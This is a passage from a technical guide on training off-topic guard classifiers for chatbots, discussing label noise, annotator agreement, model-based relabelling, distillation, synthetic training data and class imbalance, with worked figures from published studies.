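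This rule also helps a developer decide how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose the budget covers 3,000 labels and each annotator is wrong 10% of the time. Labelling 3,000 messages once is equivalent to having 3,000 × 0.64, or 1,920, correct labels. Having three people label each of 1,000 messages and taking the majority lowers the error rate to 2.8%, but is equivalent to only 890 correct labels. Labelling new messages is the better use of the budget at any error rate below 50%, as long as the errors are random and there are plenty of messages to label. The best balance may differ for benchmarks, which are partly meant to capture disagreement. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) offers a framework for choosing between more items and more raters per item.

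### What flipped labels did to LeanGuard

Na tested random noise directly by flipping some of the training labels and retraining both LeanGuard, the 395-million-parameter safety classifier, and T5, a 220-million-parameter model that outputs its verdict as text. The second column of the table shows the result of applying the rule above to the 127,465 training examples, treating their original labels as correct.

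| Labels flipped | Worth in correct labels | LeanGuard F1 | T5 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 127,000 | 0.8304 | 0.8002 |
| 10% | 82,000 | 0.8216 | 0.7868 |
| 20% | 46,000 | 0.8154 | 0.7699 |
| 30% | 20,000 | 0.8056 | 0.7543 |

LeanGuard's F1 fell by about 0.008 for each 10% of labels flipped, and T5's fell by nearly twice as much. The two models differ in size, design and pretraining, so it is unclear why T5's F1 fell faster. The LeanGuard figures also come from a single training run at each noise level. Na included no classifier that reasons before giving a verdict, so we can't tell from this test whether reasoning helps or hurts when labels are noisy.

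LeanGuard may be robust to flipped labels because it had far more labels than it needed. By the rule, flipping 20% of them left the equivalent of 46,000 correct ones. Consistent with this estimate, LeanGuard's F1 with 20% flipped (0.8154) falls between its scores with about 32,000 unflipped labels (0.8143) and with the full set (0.8290 on average).

A developer with 400 labels has no such surplus. If 30% of those labels are wrong, the full set trains a classifier about as well as 64 correct labels would. On the learning curve assumed earlier for the healthcare assistant, the error would rise from 7.3% to between 17% and 18%.

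Training on each example only once probably also helped LeanGuard. Na explains why a single pass is robust by citing earlier research on how networks memorise noisy labels. A network tends to learn the general pattern first and to memorise individual wrong labels only when training repeats them. Fifty passes through 500 examples worked well in *Safety Through Reasoning*, but the same schedule would be riskier with careless labels.

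Na also tried two training methods that limit the influence of unreliable labels. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain, and generalized cross-entropy caps the penalty from any one label. On the original labels, neither method improved on the F1 score of 0.8290 from ordinary training. Label smoothing scored 0.8288 and generalized cross-entropy scored 0.8183.

### Errors that follow a pattern

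More data compensates for random labeling mistakes because most of the labels on any group of similar messages are still right. It doesn't fix mistakes that an annotator makes consistently. Suppose questions about dental subsidies are on-topic and make up 3% of all messages, but the annotator marks every one as off-topic. A guard trained on a million of this annotator's labels will learn to block dental questions, and its error can't fall much below 3%. If the same number of wrong labels were scattered at random, about 13% more examples would make up for them.

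A guard's accuracy on a message therefore depends on the rate of label errors among similar messages. If that rate is below 50%, enough data will recover the right answer, although at 40% it takes 25 times as many examples of that kind as it would with correct labels. Above 50%, extra data only makes the guard more confident in the wrong answer. Na's experiment can't show how LeanGuard would handle errors concentrated in one kind of message, because it flipped labels at random, which spread the errors evenly over all kinds.

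Real labelling errors can be very one-sided. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) pooled public safety datasets with some private company data, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, label all 48,218 texts again. Its labels differed from the existing ones for 10,079 texts (20.9%). Of these, 9,738 were originally labelled violations, and Gemini labelled them acceptable. Judging by the dataset's class sizes, Gemini overturned at least 30% of the violation labels and at most 2% of the others.

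Avinash and colleagues blame labeling based on keywords instead of context. An off-topic dataset labeled this way might mark every message containing "Python" as off-topic, including a question about whether public insurance covers treatment for a python bite. However, the 20.9% measures how often one model's labels differed from the originals. The researchers checked only samples of its changes, so some of the others may be the model's mistakes.

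### A small error rate in a rare class

Even random labelling errors can make a large share of a class's labels wrong if that class is rare. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 real messages, of which 2,000 (2%) are off-topic. The annotators label all of those correctly but mislabel 1% of the 98,000 on-topic messages, or 980, as off-topic. The dataset now has 2,980 messages labelled off-topic, and about a third of those labels are wrong, although more than 99% of all the labels are right. If the two classes were equal in size, the same error rate would make only about 1% of the off-topic labels wrong.

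A guard trained on this much data can often classify messages correctly despite occasional labelling mistakes, because 99% of the labels on a typical on-topic subject are still correct. But developers often give rare off-topic examples extra weight in training, which also gives extra weight to on-topic messages mislabelled as off-topic. For the two classes to count equally here, each off-topic label needs about 33 times the weight of an on-topic one. The guard will then tend to block a whole on-topic subject once annotators have mislabelled about 3% of its messages, instead of 50%.

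These errors are easy to find. Rechecking the 2,980 messages labelled off-topic, about 3% of the dataset, would catch all 980. Off-topic messages mislabelled as on-topic are much harder to find. If the annotators had also missed 1% of the off-topic messages, those 20 would be among about 97,000 labelled on-topic.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people labelling rare off-topic messages will agree most of the time even if they have quite different ideas of the scope, simply because both mark nearly everything as on-topic. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

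κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of messages on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

Suppose two raters each flag 2% of messages as off-topic and agree on 97% of all messages. By chance, they would both flag 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, and both pass 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. In a sample of 10,000 messages, each rater would flag 200, but they would agree on only 50 of those. If each rater flagged half the messages instead, 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94.

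A raw agreement percentage can also mislead because it doesn't account for how often labelers would agree by chance. Thrad.ai, a company that places advertisements in AI chats, had two language models sort conversations into 13 topics. They agreed about 74% of the time, according to *Open Sourcing Brand Safety*. *RSafe* (2025) also reports 74% agreement among the 12 annotators of Aegis, a safety dataset. With 13 topics of equal size, chance agreement is 8%, so 74% agreement gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.72. For a yes-or-no verdict on texts of which half are harmful, chance agreement is 50%, so 74% gives a kappa of 0.48. The Aegis figure may cover finer categories than harmful or harmless, which would probably make its kappa higher.

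The two models in the Thrad.ai test most often confused help with schoolwork and general requests for information. A question about the causes of the First World War could be either, so better annotators wouldn't solve the problem. Thrad.ai trained its classifiers only on the chats where the models agreed. This gives cleaner labels but removes about a quarter of the data. The removed chats probably include many of the examples closest to the boundaries between topics, which leaves the classifier fewer examples from which to learn those boundaries.

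For the healthcare assistant, the developer could instead add a sentence to the scope description saying that sick pay is off-topic. Writing the sentence takes almost no effort, but someone has to relabel all the sick-pay questions.

A low kappa can come from carelessness or a vague scope, and the score alone doesn't show which. Having the same people label some of the messages again a week later can help distinguish the two. People who contradict their earlier labels are making slips, while those who are consistent but still disagree with each other probably understand the scope differently. A high kappa doesn't guarantee correct labels, because two raters who both wrongly think that dental care is off-topic will agree perfectly about it.

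### Error rates in published datasets

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic search for wrong labels in safety data. The researchers examined 11 datasets of comments and conversations, and found and corrected errors in an average of 6.16% of the labels. They report that classifiers trained on the corrected data could perform much better.

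If those errors had been random, a 6% error rate would have increased the number of examples needed by only about 30%. A large improvement from correcting so few labels would suggest that many of the errors were systematic or concentrated in a rare class.

Newer audits have found higher rates. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a safety system that judges texts against written policies. The paper also describes an audit of cases in which the system found a violation that a benchmark's label did not record. The auditors changed a label only if three people all agreed with the system's reasoning. They report changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot replies labelled by people, and 14.44% in ToxicChat.

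The audit covered only missed violations, so if these percentages refer to whole datasets, the full error rates are probably higher. If they refer only to the disputed labels, the error rates could be much lower. The auditors also applied policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons, which the original annotators may not have followed, so some of the "errors" could be differences between rules.

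The direction of the errors also seems to depend on the audit. *CourtGuard* reports many missed violations in ToxicChat, while Avinash and colleagues, whose pool included ToxicChat, found almost entirely the opposite error. Both results can be right, because that pool also included many other sources. Still, a developer who corrects a public dataset using someone else's policy may only replace one set of systematic errors with another.

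The best available figure for disagreement over topic labels comes from the geospatial search study, in which any two authors disagreed on 7% of queries. People labeling data for an off-topic guard with a less clearly defined scope could easily disagree more often.

### A few hundred expert labels against 100,000 from a crowd

A developer can replace a large set of poor labels with a small set of good ones instead of correcting them. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Google Research, 2025) gives an example from ad safety, where the baseline model was trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers.

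For the alternative, the researchers had a language model label a large pool of ads as acceptable or as violations. They then grouped similar ads into clusters, separately for each label. Where acceptable clusters overlapped with violation clusters, the model was giving different labels to similar ads. Experts labelled ads from these overlaps, the researchers trained the model on the new labels, and the process started again. The researchers tracked progress using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, between the model and the experts.

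After five or six rounds, the experts had labelled about 250 to 450 ads. A model with 3.25 billion parameters trained on these had 55–65% better agreement with experts than one trained on the crowd's labels. This is a relative gain, so a rise in kappa from 0.40 to 0.64 would count as 60%. The "10,000x" in the title refers to the reduction in training data in Google's production systems. In the experiment, the expert set was about 220 to 400 times smaller than the crowd's.

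The two training sets differed in size, in how the ads were selected and in who labelled them. Size can't explain the improvement, since the better set was far smaller, but selection and label quality both could. To separate those two effects, the researchers would have needed two more training sets of a few hundred ads each, one with crowd labels on the same confusing ads and one with expert labels on randomly chosen ads.

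Under the rule for random slips, 100,000 crowd labels would be worth only 450 correct ones if about 47% of them were wrong. Careless clicking on that scale isn't plausible. The crowd may instead have understood the policy differently from the experts, or the confusing ads may have been much more informative than ordinary ones.

The scoring also favoured the experts' labels, because it measured agreement with experts. That isn't necessarily a flaw for an off-topic guard, because the developer wants the guard to agree with the person who wrote the scope. That person can produce a few hundred labels alone.

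### Finding wrong labels with a classifier

Confident learning uses a classifier to find labels that are probably wrong. The developer divides the labelled messages into, say, five parts and scores each part with a guard trained on the other four, so that a message's own label can't influence its score. The developer then averages the off-topic probabilities of all the messages labelled off-topic. If the average is 0.85, a message labelled on-topic with an off-topic probability of 0.9 is suspicious, but one with 0.7 isn't. The developer checks messages labelled off-topic in the same way, using the average on-topic probability of the messages labelled on-topic.

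*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* applied this method to ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound, and human reviewers checked the labels it flagged. Error rates ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches, according to *labeling errors everywhere*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The method takes little compute, and people only have to check the messages it flags. But it only works if the classifier's predictions differ from the wrong labels. If the annotator marked every dental question as off-topic, the guard will learn to do the same, and the method won't flag those labels. It may also flag correct labels on unusual messages, such as an on-topic question about subsidies written in teenage slang. A developer who automatically deletes every flagged message would lose the examples the guard most needs.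 With only 100 labels, the guard will often be too inaccurate to show which ones are wrong.

### Relabelling with several models

Another option is to have several language models label each message and send only the disputes to people. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to combine nine safety datasets with different categories. Three models from different companies labelled 32,460 samples as safe or unsafe and chose the categories of any violation. All three gave the same labels to 20,133 samples. The other 12,327, or 38%, went to human annotators, who worked from definitions and standard examples. Some of those disputes were only about the category, so a yes-or-no off-topic label should cause fewer disputes.

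Mo and colleagues hired 20 to 30 long-term annotators, who had to complete training and pass an exam. The researchers rejected batches with too many errors and inspected a sample of new labels every day. This was expensive, but a single chatbot needs much less human work. Even if 38% of 1,000 messages were in dispute, one expert could probably settle all 380 in a day or two.

The danger is in the messages on which the models agree, because no person will check those labels. If each of three models is wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, only about 0.14% of the unanimous labels will be wrong. If half of each model's errors instead come from misreadings that all three share, that figure rises to almost 6%. Using models from different companies, as Mo and colleagues did, reduces this risk but can't remove it, particularly if the scope description itself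 is misleading.

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used one model to check the labels of 1,918,565 safety samples. If the model's label matched the original, they kept the sample. If it didn't, they ran the model three more times. When those runs all supported the new label, experts either confirmed the change or removed the sample. When the runs gave mixed results, the sample got a separate "borderline" label. The procedure kept about 1.12 million samples and discarded the other 42%.

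Running the same model again shows where it is unsure, but it will usually have the same blind spots each time. The borderline label is still useful for off-topic guards because a chatbot could ask what the user meant by a borderline message, whereas a guard with only two labels has to block the message or let it through.

### Expert adjudication

Expert judgement is the most direct remedy for systematic errors, but only if the expert knows what the scope is supposed to include. Experts are expensive, so organisations often want to know how useful cheaper labels are. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) discusses statistical models that estimate each labeller's reliability, give more weight to more reliable labellers and infer the most likely label. These models can also estimate how many non-expert votes are equivalent to one expert's. The paper also notes that Pinterest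 lacked an objective way to compare the quality of labelling companies or of prompts for language models.

Collecting more labels per message can make up for less accurate labels when the errors are random. If five people are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if most of the five wrongly think that dental care is off-topic, the majority will be wrong about every dental question. A model that estimates reliability from agreement alone may then rate anyone who labels these questions correctly as unreliable. A small set of expert labels on difficult messages helps to prevent this.

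### Students inherit the teacher's mistakes

A developer can also train a small guard, the student, on labels from a large model, the teacher, instead of human labels. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts with seven categories of harm. This took about eight hours on one small graphics processor, far less time than human annotators would need.

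The teacher model's random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, but a good student model learns the consistent ones because they appear in its training data as part of the task.

Cruz Filho and colleagues found two consistent mistakes in the teacher's labels. The teacher often failed to flag personal information, so they added that label to all 1,711 texts from a collection written to contain it. It also marked some prompts as safe even though they came from two collections that contain only harmful requests. The researchers relabeled about 140 of these using a smaller version of Llama Guard and 11 more using the original datasets' categories, then dropped the remaining 90. They could spot both mistakes because they knew what was in those collections, which a developer wouldn't know about ordinary user messages.

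Cruz Filho and colleagues tested whether the corrections mattered by training one small neural network with them and one without. On the main benchmark, F1 averaged over the seven categories was 0.422 with the corrections and 0.443 without them. On a set of adversarial prompts, it was 0.534 with them and 0.521 without. The researchers treat both differences as noise. The corrections affected less than 3% of the training examples, so they were unlikely to change the average much, even if they affected results for personal information.

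The teacher and its students were weak in the same categories. On the main benchmark, the teacher's F1 was between 0.38 and 0.42 for sensitive information, harmful advice and illicit acts, and the three strongest neural students scored between 0.29 and 0.42. All of them did much better on physical harm and sexual content.

Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect that unclear definitions of the weak categories caused this, although it looks as if the guard inherited the weakness from its teacher. They had also converted the benchmark's labels from other sets of categories without measuring how well the converted labels matched human judgement. If unclear definitions are the cause, a larger teacher won't help much, and the developer will have to rewrite the definitions before anyone relabels the data.

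## Training on examples written by a language model

Developers usually want an off-topic guard in place when a chatbot launches. They have no real user messages to label before then, so many have a language model write the examples. Sometimes real messages exist but developers can't get them. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues point out in *Backprompting* (2025) that the few companies with large collections of real chatbot conversations keep them private.

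A classifier trained on examples written by a language model learns to separate the kinds of on-topic and off-topic messages that the model writes. Its test messages are often synthetic too, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well it will handle messages from people.

### How the Singapore guards were built

Chua and colleagues developed their guards at Singapore's Government Technology Agency without real user messages. They first defined what counts as off-topic and listed awkward cases, such as very short or vague messages, messages in several languages, and attempts to get around the topic restrictions.

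Next, they wrote instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to produce system prompts and a set of on-topic and off-topic messages for each one. A language model tends to repeat itself when given the same request thousands of times, so they varied the subject and style of the system prompts and the complexity of the messages. They also inserted random seed words and changed the settings that control how predictable the model's word choices are. This produced more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a message, balanced between on-topic and off-topic.

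The labels cost nothing, because each one simply records which kind of message the researchers had asked for. Finally, they trained the bi-encoder and the cross-encoder described earlier on a small part of the data. (The paper gives roughly 17,000 as the size of both the subset for training and validation and the held-out test set, so the exact number of training pairs is unclear.)

These are the results on 17,201 held-out pairs, also written by GPT-4o:

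| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o Mini, asked to classify | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Nearest of six stored examples | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Cross-encoder without this training | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Cosine similarity of scope and message | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

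GPT-4o Mini matched the bi-encoder's F1 without training for the task, but it produced more false positives. Assuming half the test set is off-topic, its false-positive rate was about 5%, compared with 1% for either trained guard.

The low F1 for cosine similarity is partly due to its threshold. With a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.42, it was blocking far too little. Given its AUC of 0.89, a better threshold would probably have raised F1 to about 0.8. That would still be well below the trained guards, but the gap would be about half as large as the one in the table.

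Chua and colleagues also tested the guards on messages from other language models. Both guards again scored 0.99 on every measure for 326 pairs from Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, recall was 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder. Changing which language model wrote the test therefore raised the cross-encoder's miss rate from 1% to 6% and the bi-encoder's from 5% to 10%.

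### Harmful prompts with random scopes

Chua and colleagues tested the guards on prompts from outside their own data, using four collections made for testing safety. The bi-encoder had lower recall on GPT-4o's messages but higher recall on all four collections.

| Test set | Cross-encoder recall | Bi-encoder recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's messages | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TrustLLM | 0.78 | 0.97 |
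| Harmful prompts specific to Singapore | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Chua and colleagues conclude that their guards generalise to harmful prompts and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). But they paired each outside prompt with a random system prompt from their synthetic data. Requests for bomb-making instructions and for a banana bread recipe are both off-topic for a chatbot about tax returns, so the guards' high recall doesn't show that they recognise harm. It also doesn't show that they recognise scope, because the first three outside collections consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, and a guard that wrongly flagged every on-topic message as off-topic could still do well on them.

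JailbreakBench also contains harmless prompts, and blocking them counts as a mistake. If they were also paired with random scopes, nearly all of them were off-topic, and a good off-topic guard should have blocked them. Its precision would then be no higher than the share of harmful prompts in the set. The bi-encoder's precision was 0.84, so if half the prompts were harmful, it blocked only about 16% of the harmless ones. In that case, the guard was reacting to signs of harm, or to the style of jailbreaks, and missed most of the ordinary off-topic requests it was built to catch.

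That interpretation depends on how the harmless prompts were assigned scopes, which the paper doesn't specify. A fair test would need both on-topic and off-topic messages that people wrote for particular chatbots. Singapore's government has used the off-topic guards internally since September 2024, but Chua and colleagues report no error rates from that use.

### Distractors from a model and from experts

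*CantTalkAboutThis*, NVIDIA's 2024 dataset, includes off-topic messages written by people. The language models it used are now old, but few later studies compare human-written and model-written messages as directly.

The NVIDIA researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, such as booking a dental appointment in the health domain. For each scenario, the model wrote detailed chatbot instructions and two on-topic conversations, for a total of 1,080 conversations. It then wrote five off-topic user messages, or distractors, for each conversation and selected where to insert them. The researchers made a second version of the conversations and distractors with Mixtral, a smaller open model.

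The researchers used the data to train a chatbot with 43 billion parameters to decline distractors without a separate guard. They set aside all the banking conversations for testing. Two experts in dialogue systems also wrote five new distractors for each of 20 of these conversations. Recall here is the share of distractors that the chatbot declined, and a false alarm is an on-topic message that it declined.

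| Chatbot | Precision, GPT-4 distractors | Recall, GPT-4 distractors | Precision, human distractors | Recall, human distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43B, no topic training | 0.642 | 0.229 | 0.625 | 0.101 |
| 43B, trained on GPT-4 data | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.961 | 0.747 |
| 43B, trained on Mixtral data | 0.885 | 0.998 | 0.803 | 0.949 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no topic training | 0.909 | 0.740 | 0.945 | 0.525 |

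The model trained on GPT-4's conversations let through fewer than 1% of GPT-4's distractors but about 25% of the experts'. A hundred distractors is a small test, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference of that size.

The researchers attribute the gap to how the distractors change the subject, which a language model tends to do abruptly. After a chatbot confirms a flight to Miami, for example, an abrupt distractor asks for a good book to read, while a subtle one asks about the best beaches near Miami, a natural question but off-topic for a chatbot that only books flights. The researchers found that the experts' distractors generally had higher cosine similarity to the chatbot's previous message than the language model's did.

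The language model's off-topic questions were less subtle than an expert's, even though the prompt told it to write clever questions that belonged to the domain of the conversation but fell outside the scenario. For a customer closing a bank account, the model wrote a question about the latest trends in digital payments, while an expert asked how many pending transactions the customer had.

The experts were also testing a wider set of rules. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the distractors by the kind of instruction they violated. About 67% of the synthetic distractors strayed from the allowed subjects, compared with 33% of the human ones. About 23% of the human distractors violated instructions about tone or style, compared with 4% of the synthetic ones. Many guards aren't meant to enforce tone, so some of the lost recall has little to do with topic. The experts were also trying to make the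 chatbot fail, which most users aren't, so real off-topic messages may be easier to detect.

### Two training sets, two kinds of error

The chatbot trained on Mixtral's conversations caught 94.9% of the experts' distractors, while the one trained on GPT-4's caught 74.7%. But the Mixtral-trained chatbot also declined 3.3% of on-topic messages, compared with 0.5% for the other. Because only about 11% of the messages in these conversations are distractors, this small increase in false alarms gave it a precision of 0.803, compared with 0.961 for the GPT-4-trained chatbot.

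Mislabelled examples are the likely cause. Mixtral often wrote an on-topic question when asked for a distractor. The researchers removed many of these with a model trained on GPT-4's distractors, but some probably remained. Those examples would teach a chatbot to decline messages close to its subject, causing more false alarms but also helping it catch subtle distractors. If so, Mixtral's errors partly made up for the lack of subtle examples.

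This difference barely shows in the two chatbots' F1 scores on the human distractors, which were 0.840 and 0.870. The balance between precision and recall doesn't depend only on which model generated the training data. A smaller Llama 3 chatbot trained on Mixtral's data had a precision of 0.964 and a recall of 0.81 on the same distractors, closer to the results of the 43B model trained on GPT-4's data.

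### Harder tests or bad lessons?

A guard may score lower on human-written messages because it learned quirks of synthetic text, or because the human-written test is harder for any classifier. GPT-4 Turbo was not trained on the NVIDIA data, yet its recall fell from 0.740 to 0.525, nearly as many points as the trained chatbot lost. This suggests that much of the trained chatbot's drop came from the harder test.

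*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Mazza and Levi trained guards for four written policies, such as never revealing an employee's GPS location, using 1,000 synthetic examples for each. They measured the guards' accuracy on a synthetic test set with labels checked by a person and on a separate human-annotated set. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, before and after this training.

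| Policy | Before, human test | Before, synthetic test | After, human test | After, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling repeated messages | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Protecting privacy | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Checking an agent's plan | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Detecting health advice | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Training on synthetic examples improved results on the human tests for every policy. For health advice and privacy, the trained model did about 10 points worse on the human test than on the synthetic one. But the untrained model had a gap at least as large, so the training evidently didn't cause the gap. A developer who looked only at the synthetic test would still expect one error in 100 on health advice and get one in nine.

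The label on a synthetic example records what the developer asked for, which may not match what the generator wrote when the case is borderline. Mazza and Levi put most of their effort into this problem. They ask the generator for borderline cases, but it often writes examples that don't fit the intended label. One model therefore argues for that label before two others acting as judges. If the judges don't both agree with the label within two rounds, the generator rewrites the example using their objections. Without this step, accuracy on a human test fell from 0.85 to 0.58. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples instead, accuracy was 0.53.

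### The nuclear classifier meets the news

In August 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, announced a safety classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built the classifier from that list.

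Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect classified information, so they checked the classifier together using synthetic prompts that both could see. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that synthetic prompts were also used in training.

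The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its classifications were correct. Every error was therefore a missed concerning prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that were misclassified are the same prompts as the 5.2% of concerning prompts that were missed. This means concerning prompts made up about 73% of the test (3.8 / 5.2). That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of a few percent.

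Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, where it did produce false alarms. Because events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic.

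Off-topic guards can have the same problem. Someone writing test messages for the healthcare assistant in January can't include questions about a subsidy that the government announces in March.

### Real queries at a bank

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) of JPMorgan Chase tested an off-topic guard for a chatbot that answers common questions about a cash-management product. They trained the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on 250 real on-topic queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones. All the test queries came from real users, and people labelled 154 of them on-topic and 46 off-topic.

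They report macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one with off-topic as the positive class and one with on-topic. The first row below is a calculation for comparison.

| Guard | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A guard that blocks nothing | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3, untrained | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3, simple synthetic data | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3, *Fence* data | 0.66 | 0.76 |

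The best guard was slightly less accurate than using no guard. Its two scores imply that it blocked about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and raised about 24 false alarms. Its recall was therefore about 0.48, far below the 0.95 and 0.99 measured on GPT-4o's messages in Singapore, although the scope, the model and the amount of training data all differ.

The same arithmetic suggests that GPT-5.2 caught only about two of the 46. A model that strong should recognise obviously off-topic requests, so the annotators were probably applying distinctions that its prompt didn't make clear. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the scope itself.

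How the off-topic examples were written mattered a great deal. Gemma 3 trained on examples from a single pass through the generator also caught about two of the 46. The *Fence* method improves the generator's prompt over several rounds. In each round, a second language model compares a real query with a synthetic one, guesses which is real and explains why. The researchers summarise the explanations, and a third component rewrites the generator's prompt to remove whatever made the synthetic queries recognisable.

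That step is particularly important for this training set because all its on-topic examples are real and all its off-topic examples are synthetic. The guard could therefore get every training label right just by recognising a language model's style. It would then let real off-topic queries through, because a person wrote them. Single-pass training data would produce exactly the result Lakara and colleagues found, though they didn't test this explanation directly.

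*HaloGuard 1.0* keeps style from predicting the label by basing the synthetic prompts in both classes on real ones. It also rewrites some of the prompts to sound less polished. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), another safety guard, uses 74 open models as generators. This should make the guard less likely to depend on one model's habits, although all 74 may share some.

### Mixing real and synthetic examples

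*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic and human-labelled training data in 11 languages, on tasks that included sorting texts by topic and requests by intent. When examples were very scarce, the two kinds of data could give similar results. As the number of examples grew, the benefit of adding synthetic ones soon levelled off compared with adding human-labelled ones. Pecher and colleagues attribute this to the lower variety of the synthetic texts.

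Synthetic data also works better when the labels are clear-cut. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), a review, describes a comparison across ten tasks in which synthetic data did nearly as well as real data when the labels depended little on opinion, but much worse when they depended heavily on it. This suggests that synthetic messages should be good enough to teach the healthcare assistant's guard that Python is off-topic, but less useful for teaching it which borderline messages count as healthcare policy.

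A developer with a few real examples can mix them with synthetic ones. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) tested different proportions while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. Their classifiers assigned patents to 64 categories, which is harder than the yes-or-no decision an off-topic classifier makes. They had only 165 real patents for training, so they repeated them many times to create a training set of the same size without synthetic data.

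| Training data | F1, BERT for Patents | F1, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Only real, repeated | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| Best mixture (20–30% real) | 0.704 | 0.519 |
| Only synthetic | 0.290 | 0.183 |

The mixture scored higher than repeating the real patents with both models, but by very different margins. BERT for Patents, which had already been trained on patents, gained only 0.026 in F1. With the 165 real patents and no repetition, its F1 was 0.120, so most of the apparent benefit of synthetic data came from training for longer, as with the 500 safety examples in *Safety Through Reasoning*. With 9,566 real patents, synthetic data raised F1 only from 0.876 to 0.883.

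The poor results from synthetic data alone may be specific to this experiment. Three of the four kinds of text that Yousefiramandi and Cooney generated, such as lists of questions and answers, didn't resemble patents. Synthetic user messages can be much closer to real ones, so the best proportion of synthetic data for an off-topic classifier may well be different.

Combining real and synthetic data doesn't always help. Cheng and colleagues trained a detector for health advice in chatbot replies. Its F1 was 0.839 with real data, 0.836 with synthetic data and 0.825 with both, differences small enough to be chance. It rose to 0.874 when they trained in two stages, first on existing datasets mixed with synthetic text about other subjects, then on synthetic text derived from examples of health advice. Synthetic data has an unusual advantage here, which it wouldn't have for a guard that checks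 users' messages, because the replies that the detector will check also come from a language model.

After launch, a developer can start replacing synthetic messages with real ones. Chua and colleagues recommend sampling users' messages, labelling them quickly and retraining the guard as they accumulate. The first few hundred are probably more useful for testing than for training, because without them the developer can test the guard only on synthetic messages.

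## Too few off-topic examples in the training set

A language model can write as many off-topic examples as a developer asks for, but real messages come in whatever proportions users send them. If 99% of the healthcare assistant's messages are on-topic, a training set sampled from them has 99 on-topic examples for every off-topic one. A guard trained on that set usually lets too many off-topic messages through, partly because its boundary is misplaced and partly because it has too little information about off-topic messages. The developer can correct the boundary by lowering the threshold, but this doesn't add the missing information.

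### How the common class moves the boundary

Training minimises a penalty summed over all the examples, so 990 on-topic messages count for far more than 10 off-topic ones. Suppose a guard reduces each message to one number, x. The values of x follow a bell curve centred on 0 for on-topic messages and on 2 for off-topic ones, both with a standard deviation of 1.

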